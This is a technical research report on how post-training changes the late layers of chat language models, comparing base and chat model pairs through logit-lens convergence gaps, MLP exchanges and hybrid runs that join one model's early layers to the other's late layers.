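# Late Layers in Chat Models: Added Computation or an Override of the Base Model's Prediction

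## The question and the concepts it needs

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in very large text collections, which produces a *base model*. They then train it further to follow instructions. This second phase is called *post-training*, and the result is here called a *chat model* (papers also write "instruction-tuned" or "aligned" model). In *The Convergence Gap*, Zhou (2026) compared six pairs of base and chat models and found that the chat models settle on their next token later in the stack.

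That finding has more than one possible explanation. Post-training may make the late layers do more computation. Or the base model's prediction may form just as before, and a small edit near the end may shift the scores towards an assistant's wording. The decisive change may also happen earlier and become visible only in the late layers. Knowing which explanation is right would help us judge how much of the base model remains in the chat model and how easily someone could restore it.

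### One forward pass

The network first replaces each input token with a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. From then on every token position has a running vector, the *residual stream*, which each layer reads and adds to. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, write the step as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + F_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ and F_ℓ stands for everything that layer computes. Because every step is an addition, the last vector equals the first one plus the sum of all the layers' contributions. A layer can cancel what an earlier layer wrote only by adding something that offsets it.

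Each layer has two parts, *attention* and an *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) uses the example prompt "The Statue of Liberty is located in". The model predicts the next token from the vector at the final "in", and information about the statue can reach that vector only through attention. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. MLPs often retrieve facts, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks.

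After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a fixed table, the *unembedding matrix*, to get one raw score, or *logit*, per token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two candidates, a lead of 2.2 logits means odds of about nine to one, since e to the power 2.2 is roughly 9. The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and starts again. Each run through the layers is called a *forward pass*.

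In the experiments, the *late stack* is all the layers from a chosen depth, often about 60% of the way through the model, to the last one. The *upstream state* is the residual stream as it enters the late stack.

### What post-training changes

Post-training usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model further on a chosen dataset. For a chat model, this dataset consists largely of example requests with good replies. Reinforcement learning then rewards some of the model's own outputs and penalises others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that match people's preferences, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is used where correctness matters, as in mathematics and code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning after pretraining, groups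 RLHF with direct preference optimisation, a less computationally demanding method, under the name *preference tuning*. Both methods push the model towards replies that score higher with a person or with a small model that predicts people's preferences.

Training recipes for chat models differ a good deal. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by four stages of reinforcement learning. The first three dealt almost entirely with reasoning that a program can check, and only a short final phase of RLHF dealt with chat behaviour. *What Broke & Why* adds that developers of reasoning models often skip preference tuning. "Chat model" therefore covers several training histories, and a result from one base-chat pair may not hold for another.

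In the models compared here, none of these stages adds a layer. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers in both its base and instruction-tuned versions. The pairs in Zhou (2026), *Same Targets, Different Computation*, also share an architecture, which lets the paper's experiments run one model's layers on the other's state. Each token still passes through the same number of layers after post-training, and only the values inside the matrices differ. So "more computation in the late layers" can only mean that the model uses those layers differently. Layers that used to pass along a nearly finished prediction might now revise it.

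Some authors call this kind of work deliberation. Gupta and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions and tracked how the candidate answers ranked at each layer. In roughly the first half of the layers, the valid options (A, B, C and D) rose to the top ranks. In the second half, the leading option kept changing before one stayed on top. This happened within one forward pass, before the model had produced any of its answer. By contrast, a model that writes a 500-token chain of thought runs 500 forward passes, so it does use more computation. In this report, "deliberation" means only work across layers within one pass.

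### Reading the middle layers

To see when a prediction settles, researchers need to turn an intermediate layer's vector into a prediction. The simplest method is the *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the model's final rescaling and unembedding matrix to the residual stream at that layer, as if the remaining layers contributed nothing. Doing this at every layer gives a sequence of next-token distributions that ends with the model's actual output distribution.

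The logit lens can be unreliable because the unembedding matrix fits the format of the last layer, and earlier layers may store the same information differently. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that on a sample text, the lens produced nothing interpretable from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top candidate was often the input token in more than half of the layers. Even where the output looks sensible, it is biased. Averaged over many positions, the lens gives some tokens consistently more probability than the model's final layer does, and for GPT-Neo-2.7B the discrepancy was 4 or 5 bits in most layers.

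Their remedy, the *tuned lens*, inserts a small trained step. For each layer it learns a matrix A_ℓ and an offset b_ℓ, together called a translator, and decodes the adjusted vector:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The translators learn to bring each layer's decoded distribution as close as possible to the final layer's, while the model stays frozen. This removed much of the bias. Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the lens relies on the same features as the model by erasing directions from the residual stream one at a time. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions that mattered most to the lens also tended to matter most to the model's output (rank correlation 0.89).

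When comparing a base model with a chat model, another concern is that post-training might change the format of the middle layers and make the lens less accurate for one of the two. In the one pair tested, this mostly did not happen. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B and applied to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it, did about as well on conversations as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On general text, the transferred lens was worse by at most 0.3 bits per byte. This is reassuring for ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but it is weaker evidence that a lens would transfer after the long reinforcement-learning runs of 2026.

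A prediction decoded from a middle layer is an outside estimate and should not be treated as a belief that the model reports. One reason is that the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final answer, so a translator can combine information that the model itself combines only several layers later. The lens then shows a prediction before the model has one. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does. The logit lens has a different defect, which is that its readings are biased and drift in a predictable direction. Belrose and colleagues point out that a rational agent's beliefs should not do this.

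A layer's state can also contain information that the model does not use at that layer. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) asked four chat models factual questions and tested at each layer whether the state alone was enough to predict the model's answer. The share of questions for which it was enough jumped within a single layer, somewhere between 47% and 71% of the way through the stack. Just before the jump, the state already predicted the answer for 28% to 35% of questions, compared with 6% to 8% by chance. Rana also shifted the states for wrongly answered questions towards those typical of the right answer. This corrected at most 1% of the answers at any depth before the jump, but 83% to 97% at 90% depth. A lens reading from before the jump would therefore have found real information about the answer that, as far as this intervention could show, did not affect the outcome.

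Both lenses are also limited to the next token. A more recent method, the Jacobian lens, identifies words that a state disposes the model to produce now or later. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues, the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The middle layers yielded words such as "halfway" and "thoughts" while the model's output simply counted. The readout switched to the next token only in the last few layers. So something that shapes the reply can be present well before either of the older lenses would show it as a prediction.

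The lenses are still useful. Gupta and colleagues checked their tuned-lens result without using a lens. While a model worked on a multiple-choice question, they replaced its state at one layer with the state from a sentiment question. If they did this in an early layer, the model still answered with one of the options A to D, while in a later layer it answered "positive" or "negative". The depth where the answer changed matched the depth where the tuned lens had shown the options in place.

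They also found that in Pythia-6.9B, a base model, more than 75% of the first layer's top candidates came from the ten most frequent tokens, compared with 33% of the final predictions. About 80% of those early candidates had been replaced by the final layer. Base models therefore also revise their predictions heavily, and what needs explaining is why chat models do so later.

### Measuring the distance to the final prediction

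"Settling" becomes a number through the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one distribution p lies from another, q. For every token v, multiply p(v) by the natural logarithm of p(v)/q(v), then add up the results:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and is measured in *nats*. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, and a middle layer decodes to probabilities of (0.6, 0.4) while the model's final output is (0.1, 0.9). The divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9), or 1.075 − 0.324, which is about 0.75 nats. The remaining layers have changed a logit lead of 0.4 for the first token into a lead of 2.2 for the second.

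Zhou calls this quantity the *convergence gap* when p is the layer's distribution and q is the same model's final distribution. Swapping the two distributions changes the value in the example from 0.75 to 0.55. Belrose and colleagues train their translators on the swapped order, so a tuned lens is not trained to minimise the convergence gap that Zhou measures with it.

The gap also grows when the model's final prediction is more confident. If the middle layer stays at (0.6, 0.4) but the model ends at (0.01, 0.99), the gap rises to about 2.1 nats, even though the middle layer and the winning token are unchanged. A fair comparison of base and chat models therefore has to correct for differences in final confidence.

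### Three readings and what they predict

According to the *late-computation reading*, post-training makes the late layers do substantial new computation on the state. They derive something from it that the base model's late layers did not, and the chat model's prediction depends on the result.

On the *late-override reading*, the base prediction forms as before, and a shallow late edit reweights it. The edit can have a large effect, but it is shallow because it is a simple adjustment of scores, such as raising those of tokens that begin a polite reply, with little new processing of the user's request.

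Under the *upstream-change reading*, the decisive change happens before the late layers. The state that reaches them already differs from the base model's in whatever determines the outcome, and the late layers mainly turn that state into a prediction.

Four kinds of experiment bear on the choice.

| Test | Late computation | Late override | Upstream change |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the prediction settle? | Late, with revisions spread over many late layers | Late, with the base model's choice in the lead until the edit displaces it | Often late, though the upstream state already differs in what matters |
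| Does the chat model's late stack work on the base model's upstream state? | Yes if the new work is self-contained, no if it needs prepared input | Yes, about as well as on its own | Poorly, because the decisive ingredient is missing |
| Does an edit confined to the output reproduce the chat model? | No | Yes, or nearly | No, unless the base model's final state already holds what the edit needs |
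| Is base behaviour easy to recover? | Not by a small change, if the new work replaced the old | Yes, by removing the edit | Yes if the earlier change is small, no if it is widespread |

All three readings allow late settling, so the first row hardly separates them, and the late-settling result alone doesn't show which is correct.

The second row needs careful interpretation. Zhou measures an *upstream-dependence interaction*, which is how much larger the effect of the chat model's late stack is when it runs on its own upstream state than when it runs on the base model's. A clearly positive value counts against a pure override. A value near zero is ambiguous, because it could come from an override, from self-contained new work, or from late layers that post-training left untouched, since exchanging those would change nothing on either input. The interaction therefore means little without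 the size of the late stack's effect on the base model's state, and Zhou recommends that studies report both.

An output-only edit is informative only if it is simple. If a second network has to read the whole prompt to work out the correction, the computation has moved outside the base model. Easy recovery shows that the old behaviour is still available, but not at which depth the new behaviour took over, since one small change in a middle layer could redirect everything after it and be just as easy to undo.

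### Three meanings of "superficial"

Researchers often debate whether post-training is "superficial" or "shallow", but they use these words for three different properties. A change can be *shallow in layers*, meaning that it is confined to the last few layers or to the output matrix. It can be *shallow in token position*, meaning that it mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, such as whether the reply opens with an apology or with "Sure". It can also be *small in information*, meaning that a few training examples or a small number of bits are enough to specify it, given the base model.

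A change can be shallow in one of these senses and not in the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the residual stream has 4,096 numbers per position and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. Adding one fixed vector to the stream after layer 12 introduces only 4,096 new numbers, but it acts through the twenty layers that follow, at every position. Retraining the output matrix changes about 525 million numbers but leaves every layer as it was. A refusal that uses every layer but alters only the first three tokens of the reply would be shallow only in position.

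The late-override reading is a claim about which layers change the base model's prediction. Evidence that a thousand examples can produce a passable chat model suggests that the change needs little training data, but it does not show which layers are involved. The *superficial alignment hypothesis* is the claim that knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining and that post-training mostly selects a format. It does not specify layers either, so someone could accept it in full and still think that the selection happens in layer 12.

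## Measuring when a chat model settles on its next word

Most of the evidence that chat models settle late comes from *The Convergence Gap*, which Zhou published in May 2026. At every step of the models' writing, Zhou computed the convergence gap after each layer:

gap_ℓ = KL(p_ℓ ‖ p_final)

Here p_ℓ is the distribution decoded at layer ℓ, and p_final is the same model's output distribution. The result of interest is the gap between these distributions in the chat model minus the gap in the base model at comparable depth. A positive difference means the chat model's decoded distribution is farther from its final output than the base model's is from its own.

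The six pairs were the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 4B, Mistral 7B v0.3, OLMo 2 7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which have 27 to 36 layers. The first five are *dense* models, in which every token passes through all the weights of a layer. DeepSeek-V2-Lite is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through a few of many alternative MLPs. Each model ran in its usual setting: base models received plain text, and chat models received the prompt inside their *chat template*, the fixed markers that separate the user's message from the reply.

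Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) also found late settling in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, which examines how often a model could stop at a middle layer to save computation. They used a different measure, applying the logit lens and calculating the cosine similarity between a layer's logits and the final ones, which measures whether the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B's logits became similar to its final logits at a later layer than the base version's did. Cosine similarity ignores overall scale, so multiplying all the logits by a constant would not have produced this result. However, the result comes from only one pair of models, in a family that Zhou also tested.

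In the same work, Wei and colleagues looked at checkpoints of Pythia-12B, a base model, from different points in its pretraining. In the mature checkpoints, a long stretch of middle layers had low similarity to the final output, and most of the rise in similarity came near the end. So ordinary pretraining also shifts the point where a model settles on its next word towards the last layers. Some of the difference between a base model and its chat version may therefore come from further training of any kind. A fair control would be the same base model given an equal amount of further training on plain text.

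### Controls for confidence and for the text

Chat models are far more certain of their next token than base models, and this certainty enlarges the gap. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured certainty with a *branching factor*, the exponential of the average entropy per token, which amounts to the number of plausible next tokens at each step. Post-training reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and by as much as tenfold (from 12 to 1.2) at the start of a reply.

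Zhou therefore used *endpoint matching*, which compares base and chat predictions only where their final distributions are similar. The matching variables were the probability of the top token, the entropy, and the margin between the top two tokens. Matching kept at least 79.6% of predictions, and afterwards the two groups differed by at most 0.057 standard deviations. The chat models' gap was still larger by 0.425 nats with the logit lens and by 0.762 nats with the tuned lens. These estimates have the same sign but differ in size by almost a factor of two, so the exact number of nats deserves little weight.

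Matching can equalise only the properties it uses, so Zhou added two checks that don't use the final distribution and that score both models on the same text. The first measures the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between neighbouring layers, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that never exceeds about 0.69 nats. The chat models' predictions moved more from layer to layer, with a difference of +0.052. The second counts how often the top-ranked token still changes in the remaining layers, and the difference was +0.203. This count is more informative, because a late layer that only sharpened the distribution would not change the ranking.

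The main comparison was also hard to interpret because each model wrote its own continuation, and these were very different. The base version of Mistral 7B produced about 1.38 million tokens and the chat version about 0.50 million. Gupta and colleagues found in base models that articles, prepositions and punctuation reach the top ranks at shallower layers than nouns, verbs and adjectives do. The first token of a multi-token name also takes more layers than the tokens that complete it. A chat model would therefore seem to settle later if its replies simply contained more content words.

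To remove this difference, Zhou took one reply per prompt from the chat model and fed the same tokens to three set-ups: the base model on plain text, the chat model on plain text, and the chat model with its template. Zhou did this for four of the dense pairs, then repeated it with text written by the base models. The table gives the differences in gap, in nats, measured with the logit lens.

| Comparison | Chat-written text | Chat-written, endpoint-matched | Base-written text | Base-written, endpoint-matched |
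|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model with template, minus base model | +1.181 | +0.548 | +0.610 | +0.025 |
| Chat model without template, minus base model | +0.549 | +0.202 | +0.429 | +0.012 |
| Chat model with template, minus chat model without | +0.632 | +0.357 | +0.181 | −0.106 |

The delay is clear on chat-written text, and the confidence intervals are narrow (1.153 to 1.211 for the largest figure, 1.181 nats). Much of that delay depends on the template. The chat model shows a delay of 0.549 nats on plain text, and giving the same model its template adds the other 0.632 nats. More than half of the delay therefore comes from changing the input, with no change to the weights. This is still an effect of post-training, which taught the model to respond to the template's markers. But it is hard to describe as a fixed property of the late layers, because the markers enter at the bottom of the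 stack and can alter every layer above. When the text, formatting and final confidence are matched, the remaining difference is 0.202 nats, about a sixth of the total.

The result is weaker on base-written text. Without matching, the chat model with its template still settles later, but the interval is wide (0.135 to 1.079). With matching, the difference is close to zero (+0.025, interval −0.183 to +0.233). Zhou warns that the matching worked less well here, leaving differences of up to 0.155 standard deviations between the groups, and treats this replay only as a check on the sign. Even so, the matched interval excludes the 0.548 nats found on chat-written text, so imprecision alone does not explain why the two kinds of text give different results.

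The delay seems specific to the kind of replies a chat model writes. If post-training had made the late layers do more computation on every token, some delay should have remained on text written by the base model. The delay could come from a learned preference for assistant wording, which would have little effect in the middle of a web page. It could also come from new computation that the model performs only when it is answering someone.

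### Exchanging the MLPs

These comparisons don't show which part of the network causes the delay. To find the cause, Zhou exchanged MLPs between the two models of a pair while both processed the same tokens. A *graft* puts the chat model's MLPs from a window of layers into the base model, and a *swap* does the reverse. Attention and all layers outside the window stay the same. Zhou then measured the change in the gap, averaged over the last 20% of layers. Zhou left out DeepSeek-V2-Lite because each layer has many MLPs, which changes what exchanging them means.

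Zhou tried overlapping early, middle and late windows. The late window, roughly the last 40% of the layers, had the largest effect in both directions. Chat MLPs in this window raised the base models' late gap by 0.34 nats on average, and base MLPs lowered the chat models' late gap by 0.51 nats.

| Pair | Late chat MLPs put into the base model | Late base MLPs put into the chat model |
|---|---|---|
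| Gemma 3 4B | +0.609 | −0.822 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +0.491 | −1.015 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.310 | −0.291 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.181 | −0.142 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | +0.115 | −0.273 |
| Mean | +0.341 | −0.509 |

The delay in settling depends on the content of the chat MLPs, not just on disturbing the network near its end. In a follow-up, Zhou applied random perturbations of matched size to the late layers, and the gap changed by only 0.003 nats, compared with 0.327 for the real graft.

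The effects have the same sign in all five families but vary in size. The largest graft effect is more than five times the smallest, and the largest swap effect is about seven times the smallest. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (October 2026), a paper on how models refuse harmful requests, found similar variation across six pairs of models before and after post-training. Post-training strengthened the MLPs' push towards refusal in all six pairs, but the depth at which this push peaked moved later in the three Gemma models, stayed the same in Qwen2.5-7B and moved earlier in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Refusal is a narrow behaviour, but the pattern is a reason not to treat Gemma as typical. Gemma also has the largest graft effect in Zhou's data.

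Zhou then ran an audit with six windows of different widths and positions, on the same five families, with 600 prompts and 128 replayed tokens each. The effect of the full late graft fell from 0.34 to 0.070 nats, with an interval that includes zero (−0.048 to +0.189). The effect of the swap remained clear at −0.625 nats (−1.076 to −0.201). So taking the chat MLPs out of a chat model reliably makes it settle earlier, but putting them into a base model may hardly delay it. The graft still had a clear effect inside the exchanged layers, +0.365 nats (0.108 to 0.629), but most of that effect was gone by the last fifth of the stack.

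The audit also makes the late window look less distinctive. When Zhou swapped base MLPs into a half-width window before the late one, the chat models' late gap fell by 0.384 nats. Swaps in the three half-width windows inside the late region reduced it by 0.352, 0.352 and 0.443 nats. Location therefore made little difference at equal width, and the full late window owes at least part of its larger effect to being wider. Zhou accordingly claims only that the late window is the strongest point of intervention among those tested, not that late processing begins at a sharp boundary.

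The grafts follow the expected order more closely. Putting chat MLPs in the pre-late window changed the base models' late gap by −0.001 nats. Putting them in the three half-width late windows increased it by 0.008, 0.022 and 0.050 nats, with larger increases towards the end of the stack. However, these effects are very small, and the full-width effect is uncertain.

Late MLPs can also change a KL divergence without changing the model's top token. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identified neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B that write almost entirely into directions the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. Adding length in these directions makes the final normalisation shrink the rest of the vector more, which scales down all the logits together. The model becomes less confident, but the top token stays the same. If post-training retuned such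 neurons, exchanging MLPs would transfer the change and alter the gap. A random perturbation would probably miss this effect because it isn't concentrated in those directions. The matched comparisons and the count of top-token changes show that confidence does not fully explain the delay, but how much it contributes to the exchange results is less clear.

### What the exchange did to Gemma's replies

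A change in the gap matters more if it also changes what the model writes. Zhou had the chat version of Gemma 3 4B write freely, once intact and once with its MLPs in the late window replaced by the base model's. On 225 assistant-style prompts, judges comparing the replies side by side preferred the intact model 94.7% of the time. The replacement lowered the average score for how much a reply sounded like an assistant's from 4.73 to 3.93. On 75 prompts about safety or formatting, the judges preferred the intact model 93.3% of the time.

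Tests of knowledge and reasoning showed no matching collapse. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, fell from 51.7% to 48.3%, while accuracy on a set of reasoning questions rose from 85.0% to 92.5%. These changes amount to only two answers out of 60 on MMLU and three out of 40 on the reasoning set. A single score on 60 questions has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate loss of knowledge.

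Zhou replaced the chat model's late MLPs with the base model's, and MMLU scores held steady. This suggests that post-training gave the late MLPs little that these questions require. It does not show that late MLPs play no part in recalling facts, because a base model also has plenty of factual knowledge, and its late MLPs presumably still do whatever late MLPs do for a factual question. The results therefore give only some support to the idea that late MLPs hold the chat model's style and earlier layers hold its content.

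Format compliance deserves more attention than either of those scores. It fell from 57.4% to 41.2% on 68 prompts (from 39 correct replies to 28). Following a formatting instruction is partly a matter of style, but the model also has to understand what the user asked for and do it, which a fixed preference for polite openings would not accomplish. If post-training did add new computation to the late layers, it is more likely to show up in this kind of instruction-following than in exam questions the base model could already answer.

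Zhou chose Gemma in advance because its exchange effects were the clearest. He presents the test as a sign that the gap has visible consequences and makes no claim about other model families. In the wider set of dense models, putting chat MLPs into base models had noisier effects on behaviour. This result and the weak graft in the audit make it doubtful that the late MLPs alone produce the assistant's manner.

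### Why a late override produces the same gap

A large convergence gap could come from new computation in the late layers, or from something that rewrites the model's prediction at the end without computing anything new.

Suppose post-training did nothing except add a fixed bonus b(v) to the logit of each token v after the last layer. If the base model's output distribution was p_final, the new one is

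p′_final(v) = p_final(v) · exp(b(v)) / Z

where Z is the sum of p_final(v) · exp(b(v)) over all tokens and makes the probabilities add up to one. Every layer below the edit is untouched, so each p_ℓ is what it was in the base model. Putting the new distribution into the formula for the gap gives

KL(p_ℓ ‖ p′_final) = KL(p_ℓ ‖ p_final) + ln Z − Σ p_ℓ(v) · b(v)

The first term on the right is the base model's gap before the edit, and the rest is the edit's contribution. At any layer whose prediction already matches the base model's, the first term is zero and the edit's contribution is positive, unless the bonus leaves the probabilities unchanged.

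Suppose a 32-layer base model settles at layer 20, giving "The" a probability of 0.8 and "Sure" 0.2 as the first word of a reply. An edit after layer 20 adds 3 logits to "Sure", which changes the probabilities to roughly 0.17 and 0.83. The base model's gap is zero from layer 20 onwards. The edited model's gap is 0.97 nats from layer 20 until the edit takes effect, then drops to zero. That 0.97-nat gap is comparable to the differences Zhou measured, even though the edit does not depend on the user's request.

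Such an edit would pass Zhou's controls. Endpoint matching would pair the edited prediction with base predictions of similar final confidence, most of which took shape gradually, so the extra 0.97 nats would remain. The edit would change the top token one more time and add movement between neighbouring layers at the end. On replayed text, the difference would persist wherever the bonus favoured words that were in contention. The difference would grow with the template if the template triggered the edit. If the edit were in the late MLPs, swapping them out would remove it, and a random perturbation of equal size would not reproduce it because it would not favour particular words.

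The controls show that the delay is more than an artefact of confidence, text or fragile layers, but they do not test what happens during the delay. Their results also fit the upstream-change reading, which easily explains why swapping MLPs before the late window has an effect.

The simplest kind of override is a bonus that doesn't depend on the prompt. Such a bonus should work in any model, so grafting the late chat MLPs into a base model should transfer nearly all of it. The first round of grafts, at +0.34 nats, is compatible with this, but the audit's +0.070 is much less so. The audit's result is only mild evidence against this kind of override, because the grafts would also leave out any part of it in the late attention or the output matrix.

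### Patterns that could tell the readings apart

How a single prediction changes from layer to layer is more informative than the average gap. Under an override, the base model's choice should lead for some layers and then drop. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, found something close to this in the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The prompts asked for a one-word answer and forbade the obvious word. When the model obeyed despite a strong pull towards that word, the word's decoded probability climbed until about layer 25 and then fell to 0.22 at the output. Without the prohibition, it reached 0.93. Replacing late-layer states with states from the run without the prohibition raised the word's probability by up to 0.38, while the same replacement in early layers had no effect.

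This result comes from a single chat model with no base model for comparison, and the prohibition came from the user, not from post-training. It does show what a late reversal looks like in a layer readout. In the same cases, the last MLP pushed towards the forbidden word and attention pushed against it, so swapping only the MLPs could miss this kind of edit. Averaging over thousands of predictions can also hide such reversals. If each occurs at a slightly different depth, the mean gap falls smoothly, as it would if every prediction were revised in many small steps.

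A simple addition to Zhou's method would be to measure the distance between the chat model's middle layers and the *base* model's final distribution on the same text. If the late layers override the base model's prediction, this distance should shrink almost to zero and then grow again once the override takes effect. If the decisive change came earlier, the distance would start growing before it got close to zero. If the late layers add computation, the distance could also get close to zero, but it should then be followed by a series of revisions that depend on the request, rather than the one stereotyped correction expected from an override.

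Comparing the base and chat models' states, without decoding them into words, also narrows the possible explanations. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared them for OLMo2 and Mistral models that had received only supervised fine-tuning. Its similarity score equals 1 when two models arrange a set of inputs in the same way relative to one another. For OLMo2-32B, the score stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The distance between the two models' average states was below 1 for most layers and above 12 at the end.

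These results may make the change look later than it is. The states of both models grow much larger in the last fifth of the layers, which inflates any distance between them there. A score averaged over whole texts can also stay near 1 while one consequential direction shifts. Zhao and colleagues also report that fine-tuning only the middle layers gave 37.5% accuracy on grade-school mathematics, against 28% for the standard method, which spreads its updates over all layers. Tuning only the top or bottom fifth did worse, so the layers where the two models differ most were evidently not the most useful ones to train.

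The direction of a late shift can matter more than its size. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) studied models that take both images and text, in cases where the two conflicted. It detected abrupt shifts with the same divergence between neighbouring layers that Zhou used, and found them in both right and wrong answers. But the prediction moved towards the text in 85% of the wrong answers, whereas in 89% of the right answers under conflict it moved towards the image or held steady. Zhou's +0.052 doesn't show which answer the prediction moved towards. A signed measure would, such as the right answer's lead over the wrong one at each layer. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) tracks this lead, along with the last depth at which its sign disagrees with the output.

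Models can hold information for several layers before they use it, and post-training may lengthen that delay. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) examined how models determine which noun controls a later verb. It used a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's states, to find the layer at which the answer was readable. It then replaced states in one run with those from another to find the layer at which the answer affected the model's choice. The two layers coincided in base models, but in instruction-tuned models the answer affected the choice about ten layers after it became readable. A convergence gap would capture this delay but would not show that the information was already available.

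Sorting the extra delay by part of speech, as Gupta and colleagues did with their results for base models, would also show which words settle late. If the delay comes from a stylistic override, it should fall on openings such as "Sure" and on formatting marks rather than on the words that carry the answer. A related test is whether the delay grows with the difficulty of the question.

These methods all track how the prediction forms. Zhou's companion experiment crosses late-layer stacks with upstream states to test directly whether the late change depends on the earlier layers.

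## Running one model's late layers on the other model's earlier state

The convergence gap shows when a prediction settles. Rather than use this measure to test whether a late change still works on another model's state, Zhou (2026) joined the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of the other in *Instruction Tuning Changes How Upstream State Conditions Late Readout*. The paper's revised version is titled *Same Targets, Different Computation*.

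### The four combinations

A base model and its chat version start from the same plain-text prompt. As long as both rank the same token first, that token is added to the text. The test takes place at the first token where their top choices differ. For the prompt "What causes the seasons?", the two versions of OLMo 2 7B first differed after a few tokens, when the base model ranked "axis" first and the chat model ranked "tilt" first.

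Call the base model's choice t⁻ and the other model's choice t⁺. The outcome of interest is the logit margin between them:

Y(U, L) = logit(t⁺) − logit(t⁻)

U is the upstream state, and L is the late stack that runs on it. The subscript B marks parts of the base model, and D marks parts of a descendant, which is any model trained from that base.

| | Base late stack | Descendant's late stack |
|---|---|---|
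| Base upstream state | Y(U_B, L_B), the intact base model | Y(U_B, L_D), a hybrid |
| Descendant's upstream state | Y(U_D, L_B), a hybrid | Y(U_D, L_D), the intact descendant |

Exchanging the base late stack for the descendant's has one effect on the base state and another on the descendant's own state:

Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B)

Δ_D = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)

C = Δ_D − Δ_B

C is the upstream-dependence interaction. The late stack starts at about 60% depth, which is the twentieth of 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B. Zhou built each hybrid by replacing the state at every token position, so attention in the late stack also uses the substituted state. All four cells use the same final normalisation and unembedding matrix, so differences in the output layer don't affect C.

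Grouping the same four terms by upstream state instead of late stack also gives C. C is therefore also the extra effect that the descendant's upstream state has when the descendant's late stack follows it. A positive C means that the two changed parts have a greater effect together than the sum of their separate effects, but it does not show which part matters more.

### What the three readings predict

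Suppose post-training made the last layers add 3 to the logit of "Sure" regardless of the state they receive. If "Sure" is t⁺, then Δ_B and Δ_D are both 3, and C is zero.

C can differ from zero only if post-training changed both parts, because identical late stacks or identical upstream states each make it vanish.

| What post-training changed | Δ_B | Δ_D | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed late edit | Large | Equally large | Zero |
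| Self-contained late computation | Large | About as large | Near zero |
| A late edit that the earlier layers switch on | Small | Large | Positive |
| Late computation that needs prepared input | Small | Large | Positive |
| Only the earlier layers | Zero | Zero | Zero |

If C is near zero and Δ_B is large, the late layers could therefore be making a portable edit or doing self-contained computation. A clearly positive C supports the view that the earlier and late layers changed together.

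However, a positive C does not show that the late part of the change is elaborate, because the test can rule out an unconditional override but not a conditional one. For example, the earlier layers might write a simple signal meaning roughly "this is a request to an assistant", and the late layers might respond by making a few polite words more likely. That edit would be shallow, but it would still fail on the base model's state, which lacks the signal.

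### Results for five pairs

The five pairs were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 32B. Half of the 600 prompts were ordinary requests to an assistant, and the rest tested format-following and safety. The prompts produced 2,982 usable disagreements.

The chat model's late layers moved the margin towards the chat model's token by 0.759 logits when run on the base model's state and by 2.439 logits when run on the chat model's own state. The difference, C, is 1.680 logits, and the effect on the base state is about 31% as large as the effect on the chat state. The exchange of layers multiplies the chat token's odds over the base token's by about 2.1 on the base state and 11.5 on the chat state.

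C was positive in every pair, from 1.253 in Llama 3.1 8B to 2.534 in Mistral 7B. The share of the late effect that carried over ranged from 19.5% to 44.3%. A fixed late edit could explain that share, but on average more than two thirds of the late effect depends on the earlier layers' output.

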